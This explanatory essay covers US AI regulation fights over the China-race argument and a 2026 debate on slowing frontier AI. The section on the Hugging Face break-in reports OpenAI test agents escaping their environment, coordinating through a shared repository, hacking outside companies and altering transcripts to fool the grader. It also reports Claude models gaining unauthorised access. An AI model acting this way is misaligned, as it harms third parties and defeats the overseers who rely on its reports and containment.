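Opponents of AI safety laws in the United States cited rivalry with China, which was also a reason for Washington to restrict exports, to argue for fewer rules at home. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the early fights were over state bills. Later fights were over whether the federal government should stop states from passing them.

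### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which reached California's governor in 2024, applied mainly to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The early August version of the bill also required outside audits and set fines at 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to a letter to Wiener from Andreessen Horowitz (2024). Legislators amended the bill substantially later that month.

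Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents of the bill, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported it, according to Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, so some of them disagreed with their employers. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it, Fortune (2024) reported. Lovely complains that Li criticised the bill in an op-ed without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

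Andreessen Horowitz also paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The site gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The trade groups SIIA and CTA made a vaguer version of the claim in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which warned that the bill would weaken national security.

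Opponents who wrote to officials usually mentioned China in support of some other objection. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were catching up and that this was the worst time to add burdens, but the seven flaws it listed were about such things as start-ups, liability and vague wording. OpenAI (2024) mainly wanted federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws", and added that federal rules would help the country keep its advantage over China. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a restrictive law and feared it would harm open-source development. Near the end of their letter, they noted that America's lead over China was not guaranteed.

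Some of the opponents' other arguments make the China claim less plausible. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, and OpenAI expected engineers and entrepreneurs to do so. If they moved to Texas, California would lose jobs, but the United States would lose little to China. Andreessen Horowitz objected more convincingly that the bill also covered modified copies of large models, whatever the modification cost, so a start-up that built on someone else's open-weight model might have had to comply.

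The bill passed 32–1 in the Senate and 48–16 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of the risks of their use. Smaller models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules to rest on more evidence, and mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. He did not mention China, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

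Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi, that the governor had worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers a few weeks earlier, and now objected that the bill spared small models. Mowshowitz suspected that the veto came from concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambitions. The China claim was part of the lobbying, so it may have contributed to the veto, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

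### Earlier uses against antitrust and privacy rules

Technology companies had been making this argument for years before SB 1047. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces it through disputes over antitrust and privacy. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The next year his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, warned that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies.

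In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security risks of several antitrust bills. The CCIA argued that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, and that rules making platforms work together could force them to share data with foreign entities. Twelve former security officials then made similar arguments in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

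The privacy version of the argument assumes that Chinese companies can use personal data without restriction. Zuckerberg argued that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a proposed federal privacy law. AI Now replies that China has a growing body of data protection law. AI Now does not claim that China enforces this law well or that the law limits government surveillance, but the companies' argument was about commercial rivals. China had also been getting tougher on its own tech giants, Alibaba and Tencent, while American lobbyists warned against antitrust action at home.

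AI Now found that the race also helped companies win public money. A government commission had warned that a few large companies dominated AI, and officials proposed a public research facility as a partial remedy. But the plans relied on those same companies for computing power.

In a 2025 chapter, the AI Now Institute calls the race one of the key arguments against the privacy bill, the antitrust package and a bill on AI accountability. The chapter is good evidence of who used the argument and when, but weaker evidence that the argument decided the outcome of any bill, because the companies also had other objections. In its paper, CCIA also warned about cybersecurity, foreign misinformation and police access to data. The argument failed at least once, in 2021, when President Biden declared in his order on competition that tolerating domestic monopolies was not the answer to foreign ones.

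### Preemption, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws by adding a ten-year moratorium on them to a budget bill. That year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, used the race argument in Facebook and television advertisements about protecting America's "competitive edge". According to Transformer, the group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

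The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) gives much of the credit to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The argument had failed its clearest test in Congress. But the opposition was probably smaller than the margin suggests, since some senators who wanted preemption may have joined the majority once they knew they had lost.

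The White House was more receptive to the race argument. The administration's AI Action Plan, released that summer, begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that the plan calls for discouraging state AI regulation, removing other regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. But Trump had already made "global AI dominance" official policy in January, so the submission doesn't show that OpenAI put the idea into the plan.

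Meanwhile, California adopted SB 53 and New York adopted the RAISE Act. Both laws are narrower than SB 1047 and apply to the largest developers. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, companies must disclose their safety policies and the rules they set for their models' behaviour. They must also test whether the models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

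OpenAI used the race argument again while California was considering new rules. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, told Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent ones burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. But he also wrote that OpenAI intended to sign a European code with requirements similar to many that California was considering. So his complaint was mostly about duplication, and he proposed that California treat companies as compliant if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

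Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 in 2025. He may have found the China argument unpersuasive, or the new bill may have been light enough that the argument hardly applied. The RAISE Act also became law, and its main author, Alex Bores, ran for Congress.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which attempted some of what the Senate had refused to do. It ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The department set up the task force in January, but other parts of the order had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The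 Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered schools, hospitals, businesses and other institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, and required yearly assessments of possible discrimination. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker law based on notifying people. The race argument may have contributed, but only indirectly, by giving the administration a reason to target state laws. The lawsuits are a more direct explanation.

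On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. David Sacks said that fifty state regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The proposal would forbid states to regulate AI development or to penalise developers for crimes others commit with their products. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, and localities would still decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

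Sacks used China to explain why Congress should act, but the White House also sought votes by including sections on child protection, electricity bills and censorship in its framework. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that Republicans, who had failed twice to attach preemption to unrelated bills, now hoped to add it to popular bills on children's online safety. This suggests that fear of China had not won enough votes on its own.

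In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a different bargain. Their 269-page draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, but also imposed federal duties on companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these companies would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

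Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thought states would need to respond quickly to new risks, whereas race-first advocates often cite the speed of AI as a reason not to regulate it.

### Election spending

Both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. It promised to back politicians friendly to the industry and to fight any policy that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as borrowed from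 the cryptocurrency industry, in which a group builds a huge fund to reward allies in both parties and punish candidates who want regulation.

Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, started a few months later. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it not use the money for elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relies on Public First's own count for the network's total.

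| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's win rate is less impressive than it looks, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. According to Sledge's analysis of campaign filings in late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent far more, $50.7 million, on primaries. Sledge puts spending on the Bores race alone at $21.3 million, slightly less than the table's two figures combined.

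Bores lost that New York City primary in June. His defeat was Leading the Future's most prominent victory, but a costly one. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again. The result is weak evidence that voters feared losing to China. Heavy spending can hurt a candidate whatever message it pays for, and Bores's side lost despite spending almost twice as much as the other side.

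The industry did worse in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans the AI super PACs backed were defeated. That seems inconsistent with 41 winners out of 48, unless the two counts cover different races. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

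The Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would make federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The timing suggests that the election influenced the rewrite, since Democrats will no longer need Republican votes in the House. In the Senate they will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so opponents can still block or weaken a bill. By early December Congress had passed no law overriding the states.

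### What the laws cost

The race argument could be right even if it has changed few votes. Alexander estimated from the cost of testing that laws like SB 53 would reduce a tenfold American lead in computing power only to about 9.8. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research already test models for dangerous abilities, on budgets he puts at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train OpenAI's next major model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, so he raised the figure to 1 percent, or 2 percent with later demands such as outside audits and checks on chip locations.

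Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If equal proportional changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, multiplying costs by k uses up a share of that lead equal to the base-10 logarithm of k. Extending his figures in this way gives:

| Increase in training costs | Remaining advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
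| 10 percent | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten increases of 10 percent each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |

Even if his estimate were five times too low, the delay would still be only a few weeks. But the last row shows that delays can become serious if enough of them accumulate. Alexander replies that people who worry about this should care more about chips. By the calculations he cites, allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China could have cut the American advantage to about twofold, yet Sacks opposed safety laws and supported chip sales.

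That is a fair criticism of Sacks, but not of someone who opposes both. The estimate also applies less well to delays than to expenses. A rule that made a company hold back a finished model for three months would shorten the lead by three months, however cheap the tests were. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as Alexander describes them, impose no such wait. But a delay of any given length would matter more now than when he wrote, because China's best models have moved closer to the frontier.

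Alexander also doubts that safety laws necessarily slow the United States down relative to China. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. A small rule now might also prevent an accident that would lead to much stricter rules later. Neither benefit is quantified, so they make it less certain that the laws are a handicap but don't show that they are an advantage.

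The best reply is that companies face many state laws at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that states may define AI products differently or make conflicting demands, such as requiring companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. A large company can hire lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one may have to withdraw from some states.

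However, the number of laws does not measure their cost. Many state AI bills concern subjects such as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and consumer protection, and do not affect the training of frontier models. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and does not compare the United States with China.

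Still, Alexander himself thinks adoption is where China is most likely to win. He expects the United States to keep its lead in chips and models for about a decade, while China tries to put slightly weaker AI into factories, schools and drones sooner. He therefore accepts the race argument against laws like Colorado's original act, which imposed paperwork on thousands of ordinary organisations and might have discouraged some from using AI at all. The case against having many state laws at once is strongest for laws of this kind.

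The federal proposals would mostly override state laws on AI development, not use. The White House asked that states not "unduly burden" the use of AI, but it wanted to keep them out of AI development entirely. The June draft left regulation of use to the states, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve their rules for businesses and people who use AI. If Alexander is right, the state laws these bills would override matter less in a race with China than the ones they would keep. There is also a case for national rules on development that doesn't depend on competition with China. A company trains one model for the whole country, so a single state's requirements can affect everyone.

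## The call to slow AI development in 2026 and the replies to it

While legislators argued over how far to regulate AI companies, people who ran those companies began asking for slower AI development. Anthropic was the first, calling on 4 June 2026 for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call the use of AI to build better AI recursive self-improvement, which in its extreme form would be an intelligence explosion.

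### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the code-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how they communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, then worked together to hack Hugging Face because they believed it held some of the answers. They also altered their transcripts to trick the automated grader.

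OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The break-in is therefore limited evidence about how models on sale will behave, but better evidence about the risk inside AI companies, which have to test models with fewer safeguards to learn what they can do. That month Anthropic also reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

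Employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" a week later, on 28 July. Counts of its signatories differ because people kept adding their names. A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total was 1,224 on 29 July according to thezvi, 1,293 on 30 July according to Notebookcheck, and 1,324 by 2 August according to the blogger Simon Willison.

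The signatories wanted the US government's help with tools for pacing AI development because every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Fortune suggested that the careful language might also reflect the mood in Washington, where officials had recently made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

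Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. The signatories had written that a better future was "not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him on thezvi, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. The ambiguity probably won signatures, but it also means the list shows only that many insiders want the option of slowing down, not when they would use it.

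News of the break-in took a while to reach the wider public. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August politicians and voters were still talking mostly about data centres, which many people did not want near their homes. Concern about the break-in then merged with opposition to data centres. People on the left who had distrusted AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe began to take them seriously, and Soares appeared on the conservative host Tucker Carlson's programme.

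### Pachocki's warning and Coxon's resignation

OpenAI disclosed in August that it had temporarily slowed the scaling up of its models because of the break-in and because early evidence suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could reach a level of hacking ability that the company defines as "critical". It later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released the model on 3 September after strengthening its safeguards. The next day, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a letter calling on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

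Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his own warning on 6 September in a blog post called "An Alien Mind". He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current pace into recursive self-improvement. The industry would then have to make its safety work keep up with its models or coordinate a slowdown.

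Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined from OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in support of Coxon, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. On the same day, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

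Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger had all signed the July letter and feared that AI was advancing faster than the methods for controlling it. Coxon concluded that he should stop helping to build it. Hubinger stayed because he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and Pachocki continued to run OpenAI's research.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet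 with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, they would get desks, badges, laptops and much the same permissions as the company's own risk team. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The other steps depend on this one because a promise to slow down has little value unless someone can check it.

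Amodei's second step was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so this needs the government's help. He thought the best method was to regulate every American frontier company, which would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists possible agreements in order of difficulty: banning obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The policy writer Aditya Sinha adds in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that the last and hardest option was a full pause.

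Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but the United States and China would then have to let each other's inspectors, or inspectors both trust, into their most secret laboratories.

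### Why not in 2023

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn so much from today's models that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

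This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is less convincing about the protocols, audits and regulators that the 2023 letter also called for. None of that required more capable models, and much of it resembles what Amodei now proposes. If governments had started on this work in 2023, they might have had working institutions when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Keeping the American lead

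Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains that Amodei's plan would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if democracies slowed further, Chinese projects could pull ahead and, even if they kept control of their AI, could use it to dominate democracies militarily.

That limit may be hard to reconcile with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In late 2025 Scott Alexander put the lead at one to two years, and it has shrunk since. If it is now well under a year, the United States cannot gain a year by slowing down on its own without breaking Amodei's rule. It would need China's cooperation or a longer lead. That is presumably why Amodei called for tighter chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation as well as slower progress. In terms of the expected-loss example,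 he wants to lower p, the chance of causing a catastrophe, without raising q, the chance that China is first.

Sinha doubts this will work. He puts the plan among the cases in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. According to Sinha, those cases end when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and restricting its chips does not make it more afraid. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Amodei could answer that he does not need China to stop racing as long as it cannot catch up, but then he would have only as much time as the lead provides.

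Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since one country could have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories. He also complains that Amodei imagines AI escaping human control but treats it as an obedient tool of states when he discusses China. That is not quite fair, because Amodei does mention the risk that Chinese projects would lose control in the passage Bauschard quotes. A different weakness of the passage is that Amodei says American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, although an American company's failure to prevent them prompted his essay.

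### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei within about two days. Altman went furthest. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he says that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could have been, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

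Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an old interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. He did not commit his company to any of the three steps. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own July proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

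Sinha points out that none of them named a rate of progress they would accept. He also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company called Trump to stop a proposed industry self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three AI companies. If so, Musk helped block a way to pace AI development a month before he endorsed pacing it.

### The government's reply

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Amodei agreed in the essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

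Trump's refusal came after the essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media also dismissed the essay. Altman responded that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Sinha reports that Trump also called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever before sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

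Bessent's objection and Trump's "hoax" remark are different claims. In the expected-loss example, Bessent's is about q and Trump's is about p. Someone can agree with Bessent that China would not slow down and still believe that AI might kill everyone. That person would value a treaty if anybody could get one, and would welcome every sign of Chinese interest. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down even if China signs a treaty.

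The two claims also have to be judged on different evidence. The Hugging Face break-in counts against the hoax claim, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company and OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it, but it is not evidence of whether China would honour an agreement. The administration's actions also fit poorly with the hoax claim. It had forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a voluntary system for vetting frontier models that the administration showed to companies in August but would not publish.

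On 29 September Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each of the six executives' companies promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

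Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of its commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said at the event that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. The administration therefore accepted that companies should control their models better but still refused to slow the race.

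### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he said voluntary steps were no longer enough, and he outlined five principles for legislation.

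Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions like those of June. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

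The most original proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Banning all use of AI in AI development would be impractical, because companies have long used it for routine jobs such as filtering data. Under the fifth principle, pacing, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

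He also opposed the kind of federal preemption that many AI companies want. He argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that companies that comply with it should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. According to thezvi, he supported the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and MATCH to protect the American lead.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted some of these measures. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and it said it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

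### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day that Amodei had taken a step in the right direction but not gone far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination in the second essay. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

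His group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. This fallback is close to what Amodei recommends from the start. The two also disagree about how much the United States would sacrifice by seeking an agreement first. A pause would use up some of its lead during the talks, which would be worthwhile if that visible sacrifice persuaded Beijing, but not if Beijing was never going to agree.

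Lifland also used the group's model of AI progress to estimate what the measures would achieve. He assumed, generously, that the waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. His figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
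| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The effect is modest because companies could keep doing research with their older AI models while they waited. Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened, but even if they are several times too low, the voluntary measures would add far less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September.

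Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody, since Amodei's first objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might not join. If Amodei would, he and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about diplomacy. If he would not, his case depends on his belief that companies can build superintelligence safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

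### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the September essay with "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and claim that their lead is growing. If their unreleased models frighten them, he argued, they can slow down without anyone's permission. They face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging attack, and customers already avoid unpredictable models. He said that slowing down only if they get the regulation they prefer would look like blackmail and "another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes or controls its own regulation for its own benefit.

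This is a fair challenge to anyone who talks about restraint but never practises it. Sacks's argument is harder to follow when he tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence and, in the same post, accuses them of wanting to form a cartel. Such an agreement might break antitrust law, and if only one company slowed down, the other would take its customers.

His appeal to the market also does not address the incident that started the debate. As Sinha observes, OpenAI's agents attacked companies that were not its customers, and a customer has no reason to leave over harm done to somebody else. Lawsuits cover such harm only after it happens, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

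Sacks has used the race argument too. In August he called the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices notorious for their queues, and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A month later he was content for the two leading companies to slow down by choice, whereas Bessent thought the United States could not pause at all. Sacks may object to compulsion rather than caution, but a voluntary slowdown would give China as much time as a compulsory one of the same length.

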